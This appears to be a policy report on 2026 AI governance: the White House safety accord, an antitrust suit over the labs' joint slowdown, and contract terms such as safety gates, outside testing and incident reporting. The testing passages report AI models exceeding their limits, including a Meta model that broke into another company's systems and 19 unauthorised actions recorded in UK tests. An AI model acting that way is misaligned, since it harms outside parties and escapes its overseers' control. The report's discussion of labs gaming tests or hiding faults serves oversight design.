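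The 2026 AI accord seems to have had little public follow-up. At the signing, Trump said he might set up a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also planned to name a new official to lead AI policy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

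### The call to slow down and the lawsuit

The accord does not address a joint slowdown in AI development, which the labs had been discussing all month. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow development together and spend more effort on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, all responded favourably the same day. Within days OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)).

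Any lab could have slowed down alone, but Huamani and Chan (2026) explain in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the proposals depended on joint action because the labs were competing with one another and with China, and because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem. He wrote that the government did not have to take part in the labs' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

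On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that this makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

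The court will probably have to decide whether the public replies to Amodei amounted to an agreement. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the subscribers suing the labs treat the replies as a public agreement to "pace the frontier". The labs could answer that four executives expressed similar opinions and each remained free to do as he liked. The subscribers may also struggle to prove a loss, since they sued six days after the essay appeared and would have to show that some product came out later or worse because of it. No ruling had been reported by early December.

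### Where cooperation becomes collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, so a good motive is no defence. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

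| What rivals do | How a US court would probably treat it | What could make it illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety test results or reports of accidents | Rule of reason, and probably lawful | Sharing prices, release dates or customer information as well |
| Agree on common safety standards | Rule of reason | Writing the standard to keep a competitor out |
| Agree to slow development or delay releases | Often illegal *per se* | The agreement itself |

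Felstead thinks that joint testing, such as the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, is unlikely to raise serious concerns. The risk grows if labs test each other's unreleased models, because a tester could work out what a rival plans to sell and when.

Companies have misused safety standards to exclude competitors. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic pipe out of the US electrical code. They objected partly on the grounds that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their conduct.

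How antitrust law treats a slowdown depends on how the labs arrange it. Felstead considers a scheme in which developers pause work whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each developer decides alone, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but signing a contract to pause together carries considerable risk. They could instead each hire the same auditor and promise to stop when it finds a danger in any developer's model. That might still count as restricting output, but an independent auditor with objective tests would make it easier to argue for the rule of reason. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

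The president's signature on the accord does not protect the companies from antitrust law either. In 1940 oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The court held that officials' approval gives no immunity unless Congress has authorised it. The accord's audits and regular meetings on standards are probably lawful anyway. But if the companies used those meetings to agree on release dates, Trump's support would not be a defence.

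### Does safety work need an exemption?

Most antitrust specialists who have addressed the question in public say AI companies don't need an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business lobby, put the question to a panel of experts with a wide range of political views in *AI & Antitrust*. The most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but would benefit from official guidance. One expert would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the leading developers had already shown that their incentives do not lead them to protect the public. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law gives the labs more room to work together than the debate suggests.

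Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is much broader than the waiver for certain conversations that Amodei described in his essay. In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out.

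Uncertainty about antitrust rules could still discourage lawful cooperation. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 24-year-old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked for clearer rules on safety testing. ICLE, a law and economics research group, asked the agencies to restore the old protection for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. That would probably not help the leading labs, because their combined share is much larger.

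### Legal routes that a government can open

The Justice Department can review a plan before companies carry it out and state in a business review letter whether it intends to object. In July 2020 it used such a letter to clear six drug companies, including AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline, to share information about making antibody treatments for COVID-19, as long as they did not discuss prices. It had promised to answer pandemic requests within seven days. A letter does not stop private lawsuits, so it would not have protected the labs from suits by their subscribers.

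The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives more protection. Courts must judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance can limit damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the law already covers many kinds of joint safety testing, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. He suggests adding an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, are time-limited and are open to review.

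Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempted companies from antitrust claims when they shared information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information about the risks of advanced AI models. Under its draft, the Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

The Defense Production Act offers the strongest protection without a new law. Under section 708, companies can make a "voluntary agreement" with the government's approval and then use it as a defence against antitrust claims. The conditions are strict:

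- The president must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
- An official must chair the meetings that draft the agreement and keep a full transcript, and the public can normally attend.
- The attorney general must find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.
- The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.
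- The defence covers only actions within the agreement, and a company loses it by acting in order to break antitrust law.

The government used this route in August 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies during the pandemic. The Pentagon's suppliers could probably use it to share reports of how their models fail on military networks, since that clearly relates to defence. A general slowdown would be harder to justify under a law that officials have mostly used to increase supply, and it would need the approval of an administration that opposes the idea.

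### Could safety talk cover a cartel?

Critics of the labs have good historical reasons to worry. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing prices until a customer had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, much as Hart and colleagues later argued about private prisons. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1978, holding that companies cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. One Chamber of Commerce expert thought the decision might stop courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

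Cooperation on safety can reduce safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main US carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies had agreed to share their patents, so none could gain an advantage by inventing a better device. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to install new devices before a common date. They settled without admitting guilt. AI labs that agreed on common tests could similarly each do the minimum because no rival would do more.

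Labs could also profit from a slowdown even if racing posed no danger. Suppose four labs each spend an extra $10 billion a year on racing, and their market shares stay the same whether they all race or all slow down. An agreement to slow down would save each lab $10 billion a year, even if it prevented no accidents. A lab's support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that one is needed. Gan's common rule has a similar limitation. It maximises the labs' combined payoff, as a cartel would, and leaves out the benefits customers would lose and most of the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the labs.

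Having a motive does not prove that the labs are using safety as cover. They publicly asked the government for permission, which cartels rarely do, and the danger is real, since several have reported that their own models broke into outside systems. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The public seems to distrust the companies without opposing a slowdown. In a September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slower development would be good.

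The vaccine pledge was also an agreement among rivals to hold a product back, but it was much harder to misuse. The FDA already expected phase 3 evidence, so the pledge added little or no delay, and Pfizer, Moderna and several others had agreed prices with the government before signing. An AI slowdown would be harder to misuse if a public body decided when it began and ended, and if new companies could join on the same terms. Even the accord's audits could favour large companies, because outside auditors and board committees cost a startup such as Reflection far more, relative to its revenue, than they cost Google.

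## Contract terms that reward safety, compared across the cases

Governments have tried most of the contract terms that could reward safety, with mixed results.

| Case | Suppliers | How the work was divided | Could the buyer see safety? | What the buyer paid or withheld for it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI prototypes, from 2025 | 4 | Equal $200 million ceilings | Partly | Nothing in the published terms | No published safety results |
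| AI on classified networks, 2026 | 8, without Anthropic | Not public | Partly | Not public | Most work moved off Claude in about six months, over use limits |
| Fighter engines, 1980s | 2 | New split every year | Yes | Warranty payments and a share of later orders | Far fewer failures, partly from repairs the Air Force funded |
| Tomahawk missile, 1980s | 2 | 30% guaranteed to each, 40% open | Mostly, by firing missiles | Warranty on the whole missile | Reliability rose from about 80% to 97% |
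| Shuttle booster motors | 1 | All to Thiokol | Partly, from damaged seals | Bonus for successful flights, $10 million off for a disaster | Loss of Challenger |
| Crew capsules, from 2014 | 2 | Six missions each at first | Partly, from tests and calculations | No regular missions before certification | SpaceX certified in 2020, Boeing not yet |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | 2 | By warhead | Yes until testing ended in 1992, partly since | Fee cuts for accidents on site, none for faults found in warhead reviews | Regular checks of each other's warheads, but repeated site failures |
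| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | 8 | Separate orders for six vaccines | Yes, from large trials | Pfizer's payment waited for FDA authorisation | No company applied before phase 3 results |
| White House AI accord, 2026 | 6 | No work awarded | Only if companies share their audits | Nothing | No public results |

Buyers did best where they could check the evidence themselves and made payment or permission depend on it. The number of suppliers explains little of the difference in results. Using two suppliers got the Air Force better engines, but NASA also used two and got a capsule it would not trust to bring its crew home. The cases differ in too many other ways to prove that the contract terms caused the results, so any judgement about AI contracts also has to rest on how each term would change a lab's incentives.

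### Safety gates

Under a safety gate, the buyer pays a supplier only if its model reaches the pass mark on a safety test. Suppose two labs split $400 million equally, and one could raise its share from $200 million to $220 million by moving effort from safety to capability. If a careful lab has a 95% chance of passing, it can expect 0.95 × $200 million = $190 million. If cutting corners lowers that chance to 80%, the lab can expect 0.80 × $220 million = $176 million, so it does better to be careful.

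| Arrangement | Expected income if careful | Expected income if it cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | $200 million | $220 million |
| Gate, chance of passing falls from 95% to 80% | $190 million | $176 million |
| Gate with a weak test, chance falls from 95% to 92% | $190 million | $202 million |
| First gate, with one free retake | $200 million | $211 million |
| No gate, but 10% of the payment at risk on the first test | $199 million | $216 million |

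Cutting corners is no longer more profitable once it lowers a lab's chance of passing the test below 190 ÷ 220, or about 86%. The test therefore has to detect the missing work, not just be harder to pass. If careful and careless labs both failed 20% of the time, the careful lab would expect to make $160 million and the careless one $176 million.

Letting labs retake a test without penalty also weakens a gate. A lab with an 80% chance of passing each attempt has a 96% chance of passing at least one of two independent attempts, which restores the incentive to cut corners. A lab that fails should lose something it values, such as several months of access to the network.

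Labs can game a gate by training their models on questions like those in the test, so the buyer needs questions the labs have not seen. Officials can also undermine a gate by waiving it, as NASA did in 2018 with one of its conditions for paying for a mission. A second supplier makes waivers less tempting. If each supplier has a 95% chance of passing, a buyer with one supplier has a 5% chance of having no product. With two suppliers whose results are independent, the chance is 0.25%, though it could be close to 5% if both models have the same weaknesses.

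### Payments that depend on safety results

A pass-fail gate gives a lab no reason to do better than the pass mark, whereas a buyer that divides the work by safety score rewards every improvement it can measure. Suppose each point on the score moves $4 million between two labs, and cutting corners would gain a lab $20 million but lower its safety by six points. If the test caught the whole decline, the lab would lose $24 million, so it would stay careful. If the test caught only half, the lab would lose $12 million, so it would cut corners. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, the lab would also neglect any part of safety that the score left out.

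Dividing the work by score also discourages labs from sharing safety methods, because a lab that taught its rival a better method would lose part of its own share. The buyer could avoid this by paying each lab for its own score, regardless of the other's.

Fee at risk rewards a supplier for avoiding failures that the buyer can detect and attribute to the supplier, but the amount at risk is usually too small. In the last row of the table, a lab that fails the test loses only a tenth of its payment, so it still makes more money by cutting corners. The buyer would have to put about 59% of the payment at risk to change that, which is far more than most suppliers earn in profit. A larger penalty also gives a lab more reason to hide a failure, unless the contract reduces the penalty for reporting it, as the Energy Department's contracts with the weapons laboratories do.

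A warranty makes a lab pay when its model fails more often than the lab promised. The buyer can also infer from the warranty's price how reliable the lab expects its model to be. But someone has to count the failures. Mechanics could count engine failures, but users of an AI model miss many of its mistakes, so the department would have to check a random sample of answers. This would work for common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

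Labs could game a warranty by promising very little or by blaming users for failures. A lab might also have good reason to dispute the number of failures. Anthropic, for example, cannot see how the department uses Claude. A warranty therefore suits routine work with answers that both sides can check, such as extracting dates and names from documents.

### Outside testing

Outside testing gives labs a reason to fix faults that an independent specialist would find. A lab that hires its own tester can choose a lenient one, limit what the tester sees, or submit a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells. So the buyer should choose and pay the tester, and the tester should examine the version the buyer will use.

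Testing powerful models can itself cause harm. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a test run by the security company Irregular, in which a configuration mistake gave one of Meta's models access to the internet. The model broke into another company's systems and changed them. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests of two models. A testing contract should therefore specify who secures the test environment and who pays if a model gets out of it.

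### Reporting faults and asking for delay

If every supplier receives every incident report, each can avoid repeating the others' mistakes. But the lab that reports a fault bears the cost, and its rivals get much of the benefit. Suppose admitting a fault would cost a lab $20 million in later work, while hiding it carries a 10% chance of discovery and a $100 million penalty if discovered. Hiding the fault has an expected cost of $10 million, so the lab would do better to hide it. If the contract limited the cost of an honest report to $5 million, reporting would be less expensive.

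Congress has considered a programme of this kind. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft of the yearly law that sets defence policy, would have the Pentagon track and correct AI incidents and weaknesses. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that contractors and subcontractors could make protected reports in good faith, and the programme would share the lessons. The Senate committee's draft would create a store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Near misses may be the easiest to share, because they caused no harm.

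Under the House draft, a report made in good faith could not lead to adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", but officials could still cite it together with some other complaint. They could also give the lab less work next time without explaining why, which is easy when several labs supply the same network. It would help if the office that received the reports had no role in awarding contracts. The Wiley note adds that broad reporting rules might make companies less willing to show the government unfinished models.

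A separate Senate bill would set reporting deadlines for AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want these contractors to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and any material weakness or worrying behaviour within seven days. The contractors would also have to certify every 90 days that the information they had given was still accurate.

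The seven days start when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a lab could gain time by delaying that judgement. The Pentagon's 2025 awards exceed the $100 million threshold if officials count the $200 million ceilings, but fall far below it if they count only the $2 million first committed to each lab.

Labs also need protection when they ask for more time. Thiokol's managers had no such protection when NASA objected to their advice. A contract could let a lab postpone a release for 30 days without losing its place, provided that an independent tester reviewed the lab's evidence and confirmed that the safety concern was real. Without that check, a lab that had fallen behind might invent a safety problem to gain a month.

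Current policy makes it riskier for a lab to ask for a delay. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. A lab that asked for several delays could reasonably worry that officials would count them against it. The policies also require AI to be reliable and controllable, so officials could use the same power against a careless lab.

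The memorandum also prohibits companies from disabling or materially changing a model the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This stops a lab from quietly substituting a less safe model for one that has passed its tests. It could also delay urgent safety fixes, so the contract should provide for their quick approval.

### Leaving a supplier in good order

A gate or a penalty has little force if the buyer cannot manage without the supplier. In an orderly exit, the buyer can move its work elsewhere while the old model keeps running, and the replacement goes through the same tests. The option to leave this way rewards a lab for keeping the buyer's trust throughout the contract. A lab can resist this pressure by making itself hard to replace, for example by placing its own engineers in military units.

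The buyer can abuse its power to leave by threatening a lab over matters unrelated to model safety. A good exit clause would require the buyer to give its reasons, allow time to correct the problem and pay for the handover. GSA, the government's general buying agency, proposed some of this in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says the draft would require written notice and a chance to fix a breach before GSA could end a contract for cause. It would also cap what the supplier owed for shutting a system down.

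NSPM-11 directs agencies to find ways to bring in models from several suppliers quickly, which should make it easier to leave any one of them. If national security requires it, an agency may spend up to a year longer with a company it would otherwise have to drop, which could give staff time to test the replacement properly.

### What US procurement rules already require

The rules in force mostly require agencies to write standards, and few yet tie a lab's income to safety. The White House budget office has issued memoranda on using AI (M-25-21) and buying it (M-25-22), but NSPM-11 describes M-25-21 as guidance for systems outside national security. NSPM-11 ordered a separate policy for national security systems within 90 days and called on defence and intelligence officials to draft standard methods for testing AI by early October. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect NSPM-11's main policies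 to become contract requirements, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

GSA's proposed clause would apply to GSA contracts in which a language model handles government data. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of American AI from M-25-22. It would have let the government use a system for any lawful government purpose and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the June version removed both terms. Civilian buyers therefore dropped a demand much like the one the Pentagon had made of Anthropic.

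The June version would require suppliers to report incidents affecting government data within 72 hours and send daily updates, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Suppliers would also have to give 30 days' notice of material changes, and an agency could use that time to repeat its safety tests. But the reporting duty concerns the handling of data, so a model that gave a dangerous answer without losing or exposing any data might not trigger it. GSA took comments on the draft until 3 August 2026.

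Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing AI models, covering performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). This framework is due in June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The framework could become the basis for a pass-fail gate or a safety score, but Congress set no pass mark and did not link the results to payment.

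The deadlines are long for a product that changes every few months. The act also counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that a powerful tool used by a small team to choose targets might not.

Section 1513 comes closer to a contract term. It requires the Pentagon to set security standards for AI and apply them to contractors, through its procurement rules or similar action. The standards cover threats such as insiders and data tampering, so they would protect a model from attackers but might not show whether it gives reliable answers. The department must also weigh the security benefits against how much the standards would slow AI development. For intelligence agencies, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National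 Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a separate requirement to create testing standards that cover safety and trustworthiness.

Much depends on how the Pentagon carries this out. Hegseth's January memo on AI said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it created a "Barrier Removal Board" to target whatever slows AI down. Lawfare warned that the assessments might therefore do less for safety than the law's wording suggests. The Senate's draft for 2027 would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to test autonomous and AI systems in realistic conditions, but the department has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to Liang. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December 2026, the date on the document.

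### The government's 2026 tests of unreleased models

The US government also tests some models before release, under an executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells officials to measure models' cyber capabilities with a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

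Trump had declined to sign an earlier version in May, saying he did not want to endanger the US lead over China. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to a detailed framework at the White House. The administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan's sources said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be exempt. Companies submit a version that is nearly ready for release, and even their own employees have limited access to it during the review.

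This outside testing is voluntary, and the order gives officials no power to block a release. The testing also concentrates on how well a model can attack computers, but a model that poses little danger of that kind could still misread intelligence reports. Testing a nearly finished model shows officials what customers will get, but it leaves little time to correct a serious fault.

A voluntary review can also put careful labs at a disadvantage. In Gan's race model, a lab loses much less by waiting a month if its rivals have to wait too. The Pentagon could reduce this disadvantage by keeping covered models off its networks until the government had reviewed them. All its suppliers would then face the same wait for defence work, but not for commercial sales.

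Secrecy makes the tests harder to copy, which is a good reason to keep the questions private but a weaker reason to hide the rules. In a September letter to Trump, the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition argued that sharing a framework only with the largest companies weakens public accountability and disadvantages smaller labs. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told the Associated Press that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic (Newsday, 2026).

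### Contracts as a substitute for law

Critics can reasonably object that contracts are a poor substitute for law. A contract binds only labs that want the government's business, and the Pentagon's awards are tiny compared with the leading labs' revenue. A contract also mainly protects the buyer, but a model that helps someone build a weapon could hurt people who are not party to it. Officials can waive a term or negotiate it in secret. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, has argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan.

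Supporters of using contracts can reply that the government has to set terms for the models it buys anyway, and can do so before Congress agrees on wider rules. It can also change those terms quickly, while Basumallik and colleagues note that standards written into legislation can go out of date and be hard to adjust. CNAS, a national security think tank, expects governments and businesses to be more cautious customers than the general public. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), it says governments should use their purchases to send "strong demand signals" for safe AI. If a lab builds one safer model for all its customers, a contract could also benefit people outside the government.

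The reply is convincing for failures in the government's own work, such as a faulty summary or an unreliable targeting tool. The department knows what those tasks require and can stop using a model that does them badly. The reply is much weaker for dangers to the public. CNAS itself also recommends mandatory disclosure of the most serious risks and clearer legal liability, because customers have little reason to pay for protecting other people.

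Legislation can also fix some contract terms in advance. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would do this for incident reporting, so that a lab could not win work by offering to report less than its rivals. But the bill would cover only companies that sell to the Pentagon, so a lab with no large defence contract would not have to report the same fault unless another law required it to.
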